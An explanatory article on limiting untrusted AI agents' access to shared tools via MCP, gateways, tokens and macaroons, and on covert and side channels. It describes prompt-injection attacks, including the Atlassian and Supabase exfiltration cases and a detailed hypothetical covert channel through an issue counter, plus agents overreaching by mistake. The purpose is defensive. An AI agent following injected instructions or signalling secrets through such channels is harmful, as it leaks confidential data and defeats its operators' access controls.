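# Separate, filtered views of shared tools and data for untrusted AI agents, and what still leaks through side channels

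## Shared tools, untrusted agents and what can leak

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or filing a bug report. Organisations often connect several agents to the same databases, search indexes and servers, and some of those agents should have less access than others. The organisation then has to limit each agent to part of these resources and check whether information still leaks through side effects, such as how long a reply takes. Security researchers took up both problems in the early 1970s, when the shared resource was a mainframe and the untrusted party was somebody else's program.

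### Agents, tools and MCP servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. For instance, a server for a customer database might offer one tool that looks up a customer and another that changes an address. Each tool has a unique name and a description of its schema, the form its inputs must take (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The application in which the agent runs, called the host, opens a separate connection to each server. The model then picks a tool and fills in the inputs.

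In the Model Context Protocol, the host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only the part it needs, so that one server cannot see into another. The protocol's documentation makes the host responsible for enforcing these boundaries and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. These measures separate servers from each other but do not determine what a single server should return to two agents with different rights. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish between a tool's availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, and authorization, which governs what it may do.

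### One company, two agents

For example, a software company might have an issue tracker (a shared list of bugs and tasks), a customer database, a search engine over its documents and a server that runs its language model. Two agents use all four. The internal assistant works for the staff and is allowed to see every project. The mail agent reads messages from outside the company, files issues, looks things up and writes replies. It is allowed to see only one project, Alder, which the company develops with outside partners. Another project, Birch, is confidential, and so are the names of its customers.

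| | Issue tracker | Customer database | Document search | Model server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assistant (trusted) | read and write, all projects | read and write, all customers | all documents | send prompts |
| Mail agent (untrusted) | read and write, Alder only | read, Alder's customers only | Alder's documents only | send prompts |

An untrusted agent is one whose requests may be harmful, so the company's safety must not depend on its good behaviour. The mail agent is untrusted because anyone with its address can send it text. Prompt injection is text, in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a message about a login bug might end with a line telling the agent to look up Birch's largest customer and quote the name in the reply. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions, and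 Zhou and Zhang trace the difficulty to this mixture. A conventional program's sequence of calls is fixed in code, separate from the data, whereas an agent works out its next call from text that contains both instructions and outside observations. Their principle is that what an agent reads may influence its decisions without granting it any authority. Under this principle, the agent can use the message's description of the bug but is not entitled to open Birch because the message tells it to.

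An agent can also do the same damage by mistake, without an attacker. The user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations, and different ways of reaching that goal may use different data. When asked to find duplicates of a bug, the mail agent might search every project to be thorough. It may still return the right answer, so Zhou and Zhang do not accept a completed task as evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. A model may also have unintended aims that conflict with the company's.

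In all three cases, the tracker receives the same well-formed request for a Birch record from the mail agent. The company can refuse it without knowing whether an attacker, a mistake or an unwanted aim caused it. This is the main advantage of restricting access over judging what an agent is trying to do.

### Views and the reference monitor

An access policy is a set of rules stating which client may perform which operation on which data. Here, a client is any program or agent that sends requests to a shared service, though in MCP the word means only the component of a host that talks to one server. A view is the part of a shared resource that one client can see and act on. The mail agent's view of the tracker consists of Alder's issues and the operations the agent may perform on them.

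A partition divides the resource itself into parts, each used by one client or group of clients. The company could keep one search index and drop Birch documents from the mail agent's results, or it could build a separate index for Alder. The mail agent would get the same documents either way. But with one index, the two agents still share its underlying parts, such as word statistics and storage, and anything they share could leak information.

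*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the classic requirements for a mechanism that enforces a policy. The US Air Force wanted to process data of several classification levels on one machine, for users who were not all cleared to see everything on it. Anderson's panel guessed that doing this securely might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. Most defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who is in much the same position as the mail agent.

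The panel's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson drew the list as a matrix with users and programs in the rows, resources in the columns and privileges in the cells. The table above is a matrix of this kind. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

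- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checks can do anything.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the checks, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the day, failed these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a device, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always apply. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

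The requirements carry over to agents with little change. The company might put a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through, between its two agents and the four services. A maintenance port on the customer database that bypasses the gateway would break the rule that the monitor always be invoked. A gateway that uses a second language model to judge whether each request looks reasonable would hardly be small enough to verify, though the model might be useful as an extra check. Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions, including working hardware, protected communications and reliable identification of every user. Identifying agents reliably is itself a problem.

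### Lampson's confinement problem

A reference monitor controls what a program can reach. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks what a program can do with data it has properly been given. A customer gives confidential input to a service, a program that someone else owns, and wants to be sure the service cannot transmit the input to its owner. Lampson named this the confinement problem. He noted that leaks are harder to notice than bad work, because the customer can see wrong outputs but a leak usually leaves no trace. An agent under prompt injection is like Lampson's service, and whoever wrote the injected text is like the service's owner.

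Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the channels into three kinds.

*Storage channels* use anything the service can write and an outside program can read. The service might keep the data in its own memory until its owner calls it, write a file into the owner's directory, or send the owner's process a message. In the company, the internal assistant could copy the name of a Birch customer into an Alder issue, where the mail agent would find it.

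*Legitimate channels* carry information the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the service's bill, whose amount can encode a few bits, or a few tens of bits, of the customer's data.

Lampson originally defined *covert channels* as those "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a program running at the same time can detect the pattern in the machine's performance. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code still gets the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has some effect on performance.

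One of his storage channels works without either program writing anything into a file. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program has it open. The service can signal a 1 by holding a data file open and a 0 by closing it, and the owner reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing and noting whether the attempt fails. Two more files serve as clocks. The service sets the data file and then opens the first clock file to show that the bit is ready. The owner reads the bit and opens the second clock file to acknowledge it. Both then close their clock files and begin again. With these three files the service can send its owner a stream of any length, using only permission to read files that the owner can write.

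Lampson considered it impractical to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, since even reading a disk involves the operating system. He instead required that everything it calls be either confined too or trusted. For legitimate and covert channels, the confined program's caller must be able to determine what goes into them, for instance by fixing the bill in advance. The operating system must then hold the program to that, if necessary by slowing it down or generating unneeded disk traffic. Enforcing this may take a lot of resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels, meaning the rate at which they can carry information.

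Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". To remove timing signals altogether, each program would have to run in a virtual time that depended only on its own activity. Lipner doubted that this was possible, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. The mail agent also gets information about time from outside, through the timestamps on its incoming messages.

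### Side channels and covert channels

Later writers used "covert" more broadly. A technical bulletin on Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, describes the classic "storage covert channel" as one process filling a shared table while another, with a lower authorization, checks whether the table is full. Lampson would have called this a storage channel rather than a covert one. In the broader usage, a covert channel is any unintended effect that two cooperating parties use to send information past the access rules. A side channel is an unintended effect that lets an observer learn something without the victim's cooperation. The same physical effect can serve as either, depending on whether someone is using it to send information.

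Suppose the company's issue tracker numbers issues in a single sequence across all projects, and the mail agent can see only the Alder project. The agent files an Alder issue and gets number 4,812. An hour later it files another and gets 4,840. If Alder's list shows nothing new in between, people and agents on other projects filed 27 issues in that hour. If Birch is the only other active project, the agent has measured how busy Birch is, and a sudden jump might reveal an outage or an approaching launch. This is a side channel, because ordinary bug filing on Birch gives information to an agent that can't see the project.

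For the covert channel, suppose an outsider has planted instructions in a Birch document that the internal assistant reads. The easiest leak would be to write the secret into an Alder issue, so suppose also that once a task has touched Birch, the company blocks the assistant from writing to Alder for the rest of that task. The assistant can still send the secret through the shared issue counter. Each minute, it files one Birch issue to send a 1 or none to send a 0. The mail agent, following instructions from the same outsider, files a trivial Alder issue at the end of every minute. If the new issue's number is two higher than that of the agent's last issue, the bit is 1, and if it is one higher, the bit is 0. Five bits can encode a letter, so a twelve-letter customer name takes 60 bits, or one hour. Issues filed by other staff would corrupt some of the bits, but the two agents could repeat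 the message until it got through. The mail agent then puts the name in a reply to the outsider.

The tracker is working properly in both stories. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* says that a covert channel in a secure system is typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly. Exploiting one usually requires a Trojan horse, a planted program that runs with access to the secret. Here, the manipulated assistant acts as the Trojan horse. The paper adds that malicious users can exploit some special kinds of channel directly, without a Trojan horse. These are close to what "side channel" means today.

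The company can make a side channel less informative by changing how its own staff and programs behave, for example by filing Birch issues in one batch at night. This does little against a sender who is deliberately trying to signal and can choose the encoding that best survives those changes.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines "nothing leaks" in a way that does not depend on listing every channel in advance. It models a system as a state machine in which users issue commands, each command may change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group sees.

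To state this precisely, let *w* be a history, meaning any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it. Let purge(*w*) be the same history with every command of the protected group deleted. The protected group does not interfere with an observer *u* if, for every possible history *w*,

output(*w*, *u*) = output(purge(*w*), *u*)

where output(*w*, *u*) is what *u* sees after the system has run through *w*. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, whose restatement of the definition also calls the deletion "purge", suggests thinking of each request by the observer as an experiment to learn something about the history. The system is secure if no experiment can tell the real history from the purged one.

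This is slightly too strong for the company, because the internal assistant also files Alder issues, and the mail agent should be able to see those. Goguen and Meseguer provided for such cases with a version that deletes only certain commands of certain users. Here the purge should remove the assistant's commands on Birch and keep its commands on Alder.

The last issue in the tracker is number 4,811. The assistant files two Birch issues, and then the mail agent files an Alder issue and sees the number 4,814. If the two Birch commands are purged from the history, the mail agent sees 4,812 instead. The formula requires these outputs to match, so the issue counter violates noninterference.

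Access control worked as designed. The assistant was allowed to file Birch issues, the mail agent was allowed to file an Alder issue and learn its number, and a monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements would have approved every step. The mail agent never read a Birch record. The information leaked through a counter, which the policy doesn't cover because it governs records, and the counter isn't part of any record or listed in any cell of the table.

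Rushby proved that access control can guarantee noninterference under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that everything a client receives depends only on stored values the policy lets it observe, and that if one client can alter a value another can observe, the policy permits information to flow from the first to the second. The counter cannot satisfy both. If the policy doesn't let the mail agent observe the counter, the mail agent's output depends on a hidden value, which breaks the first condition. If the policy does let it, work on Birch alters something the mail agent can observe, which breaks the second condition because the policy forbids that flow. Rushby found the same gap in the Bell–La Padula model, an influential formal model of military access control. The model blocks forbidden flows through the objects it recognises but does not constrain flows through its own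 machinery, such as the access tables.

The definition leaves out three kinds of leak. It treats users as outside the machine, so if the assistant reads a Birch name and types it into an Alder issue, the narrower purge leaves the Alder command in place and the formula shows no interference. It compares histories from a single starting state, so it does not cover Birch records that already exist at the start, unless their creation counts as part of the history. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded inference from permitted data, so if Alder's own documents happen to reveal something about Birch, that does not count as interference.

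Noninterference also forbids too much. The company may want a manager to review a summary of Birch and release it to Alder's partners, but under the basic definition, any influence of Birch on the mail agent is a violation, even through the manager. Rushby, building on work by Haigh and Young, handles this by changing the purge so that it keeps a Birch action in the history if the manager acts afterwards and could have passed on its effect, and deletes the other Birch actions.

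Finally, the test result depends on what counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function contains all the information the system gives a user. The company can fix its tracker by numbering each project's issues separately, so that the number on a new Alder issue no longer depends on Birch. The tracker may then pass the test if only the reply's text counts as output, but if its arrival time counts too, the tracker still fails whenever a burst of work on Birch slows it down. Response times can also reveal what text other clients have recently sent to the model server, which both agents may use without restriction.

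## How a shared service knows which agent is asking

Anderson assumed reliable identification, which takes some care with an agent because the company does not trust the language model that writes each request. Suppose the tracker's search tool had a *caller* argument that the mail agent normally filled in with its own name. An injected instruction could make the model write "internal assistant" instead, and the tracker would return Birch's issues. The caller's identity therefore has to reach the tracker by a route the model cannot write to.

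### One request, from agent to view

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each running copy of an agent its own network identity. When a message arrives for an agent, a program called the orchestrator starts a fresh copy of that agent in its own group of containers, which are isolated environments on a shared machine. It also obtains an X.509 certificate for the copy, a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. The copy proves its identity as each network connection opens, before any application code runs. By default, the orchestrator stops the copy after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity.

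On a platform of this kind, a request from the mail agent would go through five steps:

1. The orchestrator starts the mail agent and gives it an identity.
2. The model writes a tool call that searches the tracker for "login".
3. A proxy beside the agent sends the call over a connection that only the holder of the mail agent's key can open.
4. The gateway reads the agent's name from the connection, checks that this agent may use the tracker at all, and passes the name on with the call.
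5. The tracker looks up the name in its access table, finds Alder, and searches only Alder's issues.

The model controls only the second step. If it asks for Birch, the tracker searches Alder's issues for the word "Birch".

Some tool arguments can still let one agent reach another's data. The July 2026 revision of MCP dropped sessions, so each request stands alone. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a server that needs to remember something between requests creates a handle, such as a shopping cart ID, and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. Suppose the internal assistant starts an export of Birch's issues and gets the handle "export-311". If the tracker looks up exports by handle alone, the mail agent can download Birch's issues by guessing the number. The guidance recommends making handles random and storing each one under the user ID from the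 verified token. The tracker would then look for an "export-311" belonging to the mail agent and find nothing.

### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can call a service under its own identity, on behalf of a particular user, or through an account that several agents share. The choice determines how narrowly the service can filter the agent's view.

| Arrangement | Caller the tracker sees | View the tracker can apply |
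|---|---|---|
| Agent's own identity | Mail agent | The mail agent's view |
| On a user's behalf | Internal assistant, for a named employee | Only what both may see |
| Shared service account | Agent platform | One view for all agents |

The mail agent suits an identity of its own because it answers outsiders and works for no particular employee. The internal assistant is a harder case. An employee without access to Birch might ask it for a summary of that project. If the assistant's request to the tracker names only the assistant, which is allowed to read everything, the tracker returns the Birch issues and the employee gets the summary. The tracker can refuse if the request also names the employee.

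OAuth, a family of standards for giving programs limited access to accounts, can record both names. Muruaga (2026) explains in *Bounded Agents* that with OAuth's Token Exchange, a token can list each party that has acted in a chain and state who may act for whom. But the standard does not define how rights should shrink from one party to the next.

A shared service account is the easiest option to set up, since every agent uses the same credential. The tracker then cannot distinguish the mail agent from the internal assistant, so it has to give both agents all the access that either one needs, which here means every project. A gateway in front of the tracker could still restrict the mail agent, but the tracker could not catch the gateway's mistakes, and its logs would show a single caller.

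Companies may also want to decide centrally which agents can act for which employees. An optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives this decision to the identity provider, the system through which staff log in. According to WorkOS, a login-software vendor, the provider issues a short-lived signed statement that a given user may let a given client reach a given server, with listed permissions. Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software, supports the extension in a private beta. Its server checks the identity provider's statement, then issues its own limited token. The MCP documentation tells servers to recognise users by a stable identifier in the statement and to use email addresses only for matching older accounts.

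### The confused deputy

A service can identify its caller correctly and still grant too much access if the caller is working for somebody else. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988, after an incident with a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

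The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, the system and the user, and it could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that combines the name of a file with the right to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file. This user had none for the billing file, so could not have directed the output there.

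The company's tracker could easily have the same flaw. Its MCP server handles requests from both agents, so a developer might give it an administrator's password for the tracker's database. If the mail agent then asked for a Birch issue by number, the server would fetch it with that password, and the database would treat the request as a valid one from an administrator. To prevent this, the server must check the mail agent's rights itself or use a database credential that carries only those rights.

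An agent can also be the deputy. *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack that security researchers demonstrated on Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider files a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee runs an AI action on the ticket, the agent follows the instructions with the employee's privileges and copies internal data into the outsider's ticket. Naming the employee in each request would not have stopped this, because the employee was entitled to see the data.

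The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes a third version, in which an attacker bypasses a consent screen. An MCP proxy server connects many clients to an outside service, such as a calendar, and uses one fixed client ID with that service for all of them. When a user approves the proxy, the service stores a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, lists their own web address as the destination for authorization codes, and sends the user a link. If the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The attacker receives a code, exchanges it for a token and uses the calendar as that user. The protocol therefore requires such proxies to record which clients each user has approved and to ask the user about every new one.

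### How MCP handles tokens

These rules affect a large number of systems. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the MCP software kits at more than 400 million a month. The current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), builds on OAuth 2.1. The MCP server holds the protected data, the client makes requests for the agent, and an authorization server issues access tokens. When a client acts for a user, it obtains a token as follows:

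1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server's details and, usually, which scopes (named permissions) it needs.
2. The client creates a random secret and opens the authorization page in the user's browser. The page's address includes a hash of the secret and the name of the MCP server the client wants to reach.
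3. The user approves, and the browser brings back a short code.
4. The client sends the authorization server the code and the original secret, and receives a token. Someone who intercepted only the code could not do this.
5. The client puts the token in the header of every later request, where the MCP server checks it.

The header is separate from the tool arguments, so a well-built client never needs to show the token to the model.

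Each token is valid for one MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for any other. A malicious tracker server therefore cannot use the mail agent's token at the customer database's server. If the tracker's server needs to call another service, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token and forbids forwarding the client's. Forwarding would let clients bypass limits and monitoring that depend on who holds the token. It would also make the logs harder to interpret, and an attacker who took over one service could use the tokens found there at others.

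The separate token identifies the tracker's server, but it may not show the second service that the mail agent started the request. Unless the token also identifies the mail agent, or the tracker's server limits its own requests, the server could be tricked into using its own access on the agent's behalf, as happened with Hardy's compiler.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers that communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from their environment instead. Anyone holding a stolen token can use it, so the specification recommends short token lifetimes. When a token lacks a needed permission, the server's refusal should list the missing scopes. If the company named its scopes after projects, the mail agent could learn from such a refusal that Birch exists.

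Scopes can also be too coarse for the policy behind them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this limit correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service finds this credential valid and would deliver any message to any recipient.

### Credentials that can only be narrowed

A credential can include its own restrictions. Suppose the mail agent hands part of a task to a helper agent that looks for duplicate bugs and only needs to read Alder's issues. With an ordinary token, the mail agent would have to request a more restricted one from the authorization server or share its own token with the helper. The holder of a macaroon, a kind of credential that researchers at Google published in 2014, can add restrictions to it without contacting anyone.

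Macaroons use HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short signature. Nobody can feasibly compute the signature without the key or work backwards from the signature to the key. The tracker keeps a secret key *K* and gives the company's agent platform a macaroon for full access. It consists of an identifier and a first signature:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "tracker-access-17")

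The platform wants the mail agent to see only Alder. It adds a restriction and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "project = Alder")

It gives the mail agent the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀ to itself. The mail agent does the same for its helper:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read")

The helper sends the tracker the identifier, both restrictions in order and *s*₂. The tracker starts from *K*, recomputes all three signatures and compares the last one with *s*₂. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

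Suppose an injected instruction tells the helper to change an issue. The helper would have to remove "operation = read", but the tracker would then require *s*₁, which the helper does not have. Removing "project = Alder" would require a signature made with *s*₀. The helper can add "project = Birch", but the tracker would then require the issue to belong to both projects, and no issue does.

The construction prevents the helper from getting more access than the mail agent had, but a manipulated mail agent could still hand over all of that access by passing on *s*₁. The construction also can't correct a first restriction that was too loose. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that matches permissions to the meaning of a task and carries them in macaroons. They note that choosing the scope may depend on a model, while the cryptography only stops later delegation from widening it.

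Macaroons with fixed restrictions also do not track how many actions agents have taken. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates that permission to two others. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the agents have already done.

### Delegation and forbidden combinations

Muruaga's system, published in August 2026, keeps such a record in the gateway, where the model cannot alter it. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it may not take (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the one for the second agent's role:

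(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The new agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits all the prohibitions from each. The company also gives each resource a "blast radius" between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if this number fits within what remains of the agent's damage budget.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one delegation to the next, though it can stay the same size at every step. The proof requires each agent to inherit what earlier agents have spent. Suppose the mail agent has a limit of 0.8 and has spent 0.3, so it can reach resources rated up to 0.5. Its helper has a limit of 0.7. If the helper inherits the 0.3, it can reach resources rated up to 0.4. If its spending started again at zero, it could reach resources rated up to 0.7, more than the mail agent can. The proof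 also assumes that the company rates resources consistently.

A second theorem concerns actions that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as reading a confidential file and sending an email outside the company. The gateway remembers which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can then produce a forbidden outcome, under these assumptions:

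- Every forbidden outcome requires some pair of action types, and the list includes at least one such pair for each outcome.
- The gateway decides on one action at a time. Otherwise two agents could each pass the check before either action appeared in the record.
- The list does not change during the session.

The proof is short, because whichever action came second in a pair would have failed the check. Writing the list of forbidden pairs is harder. The mail agent's job is to read issues and send replies outside the company, so a ban on combining "read" with "send outside" would stop it from working. The company would need separate action types for reading Alder and reading anything confidential. Some attacks avoid every listed pair by adding an intermediate step, such as copying a file before sending it, so the system can also forbid longer sequences.

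Muruaga tested the system on InjecAgent, a public set of prompt-injection cases. With the full list of pairs, none of the 544 data-theft attacks succeeded. Removing one pair let 39.9 percent of them through, so the result depends as much on the list as on the mechanism. Of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4 percent still succeeded, because each needed only one action within the agent's scope.

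A second test used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, and simulated this by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the system, 75 to 100 percent of attempts to send data out succeeded, and with it none did. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive attacks and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation, such as creating false calendar events. The last two reductions came mainly from a further check that compares each action with the task the user declared at the start. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as the real task.

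Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the protection reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks in the study, and nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine. The record also covers only one session, so an agent that reads a secret in one session and sends it in the next gets past the check. The mail agent could leak a secret this way if each incoming email starts a new session.

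### Keeping secrets out of the agent's container

An agent that can read a credential can also copy it into an email, however little access the credential grants. Agyn addresses this by running each MCP server in a separate container beside the agent's. The containers have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection. The platform places a secret only in the container that needs it, usually the MCP server's, and never in the agent's. When the mail agent looks up a customer, it calls the server over the local connection, and the server adds the database password.

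An injected instruction can then still make the agent call the tool, but not reveal the password. The server could still be a confused deputy, because it will use its password for any call it accepts. Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach services without permission. They support this by describing the design and comparing its features with those of four other platforms, but their paper includes no attack tests. They also list unfinished work, including extending the coverage of the fine-grained permissions that govern who can use each agent.

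Other designs give the intermediary more to check. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out only that operation. This limits both whether a manipulated agent can see a secret and what it can do with one.

### Two failures in 2025

Asana, which makes work-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug and, as Lyons reported for The Register, took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), a security company, Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts to other users of the MCP server. No outside attacker caused the incident. According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), the information could include task details, comments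 and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers.

The failure was in the last step, where the service uses a caller's identity to select a view of the data. Requests from one customer's users could return another customer's data. Asana did not publish the coding error, so it is unclear whether the server lost track of the caller's organisation or failed to filter by it. *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (SANS NewsBites, 2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection to the server. The reset would fit a fault in how the server tied connections to customers, but it is also a sensible precaution after almost any leak of this kind.

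In the other case, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack using Supabase, a hosted database service. A developer had connected a coding agent to a database of support tickets through Supabase's MCP server. The database had row-level security, rules that decide which rows each caller may see, but the agent used an administrative credential that bypassed them. Posing as a customer, the researchers filed a ticket that told the agent to read a table of secret tokens and post its contents in the ticket. When the developer asked to see recent tickets, the agent followed these instructions, and the researchers could read the tokens in the reply.

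The weakness in this case was the credential, which the database recognised correctly and, as designed, exempted from row rules. A credential limited to the support tickets would have kept the tokens out of reach even though the injection succeeded. Read-only access would have stopped the agent from posting the tokens in the ticket, but the agent could still have read them and sent them out through any other tool it had.

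## Filtering the tool list and checking each call

Many services cannot issue a credential as narrow as the one the coding agent needed in the Supabase case. The company's tracker, for example, might offer only one permission to read issues in every project. A gateway can enforce the narrower limit instead. It holds the broad credential, shows each agent only some of the tools, and checks every call before passing it on.

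### From the tool list to the reply

In *Advanced authentication and authorization for MCP Gateway* (2025), Red Hat, a software company, describes a gateway that puts several MCP servers behind one address. Without further rules, an agent that asks for the tool list gets every tool on every server. Red Hat's gateway narrows this as follows:

1. The agent asks for the list of tools.
2. An authorization component looks up which tools the caller may use and writes their names into a signed header.
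3. The gateway verifies the signature and removes all other tools from the list.
4. The agent calls a tool.
5. The gateway checks that the caller may use that tool on that server, then forwards the call.

Red Hat's published rules for the last step cover only the tool's name. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that also checks the arguments and the reply. It can refuse a call, hold it until a person decides, or narrow its arguments before forwarding it. The gateway removes forbidden records from the reply, then forbidden fields, and then masks sensitive text such as passwords in what remains. It filters records first because the rule for keeping a record may depend on a field the agent must not see.

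The owner of a data source and the builder of an agent can both write rules for this gateway. The owner sets the most that any agent may get from the source, and the builder can only restrict that further. Millstone and colleagues prove that adding a restriction never gives an agent more, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The proof assumes, among other things, that every call and reply passes through the gateway and that the agent cannot choose which identity the gateway sees.

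### A policy for the mail agent

Suppose the company's tracker now numbers each project's issues separately, as in ALDER-12, and that its tools take the project as an argument, because the internal assistant has to choose among projects. A small policy for the mail agent's use of the tracker and the customer database could look like this:

```
allow   search_issues   when project = "Alder"
allow   get_issue       when issue starts with "ALDER-"
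allow   create_issue    when project = "Alder"
allow   find_customer   when project = "Alder"
remove  linked_issues   from every reply
refuse  everything else
```

The rule about linked issues exists because an Alder issue may link to a Birch issue, and the link shows the Birch issue's title. No rule allows the tracker's *delete_issue* and *export_project* tools, so the gateway leaves them out of the mail agent's list.

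The mail agent calls *search_issues* with the project "Alder" and the text "login". The call matches the first rule, so the gateway allows it and forwards it to the tracker. The tracker returns three issues. The gateway deletes the linked issues from each and gives the rest to the agent.

An injected email tells the agent to call *export_project*, a tool hidden from the agent's list. The model can still write that name in a call, but the gateway finds no rule allowing the call and refuses it, so the tracker never receives it.

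The mail agent calls *search_issues* again, this time with the project "Birch". The agent may use this tool, but not with that project as an argument, so the gateway refuses the call.

The model might also leave the project out, and the tracker might then search all projects, so the gateway has to treat a missing argument as a failed condition or fill in "Alder" itself. Filling in conditions is easy to get wrong when the tracker accepts free-form queries. Suppose the agent sends *login OR project = Birch*. If the gateway just appends *AND project = Alder*, the search will usually return every issue that mentions "login", in all projects, because most query languages apply AND before OR. The gateway has to put the agent's whole query in brackets first. Millstone and colleagues require a gateway to refuse any query that it cannot combine safely. In their tests, the simulated services mishandled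 combined queries in 116 trials, and in 65 of those the filter became broader.

### Why hiding a tool is not authorization

Removing a tool from the list hides its entry from the model, but the tool server will still run the tool for anyone who calls it by name. The model could get the name from an injected message or from the product's public documentation in its training data.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, tested list filtering and call checking separately. Their gateway turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that records the kinds of action requested, the data involved and an expiry time. For example, a request to summarise this month's records produces a certificate that allows reading but not exporting. The gateway hides tools that the certificate does not cover and checks each call against the certificate's limits.

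In a small scripted test with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, filtering the list without checking calls let two unsafe actions through. Checking calls without filtering let none through, though it left high-risk tools in view that the tasks did not need. Zhu and Wang then gave three open-weight models 54 attack tasks each:

| Model | Unsafe calls proposed, full list | Unsafe calls proposed, filtered list | Unsafe calls accepted, filtered list and call check |
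|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 44.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.9% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.6% | 70.4% | 0% |

Filtering reduces the number of bad calls because a model is less likely to try a tool it has not been shown. The remaining bad calls were excessive requests to tools that had to stay visible.

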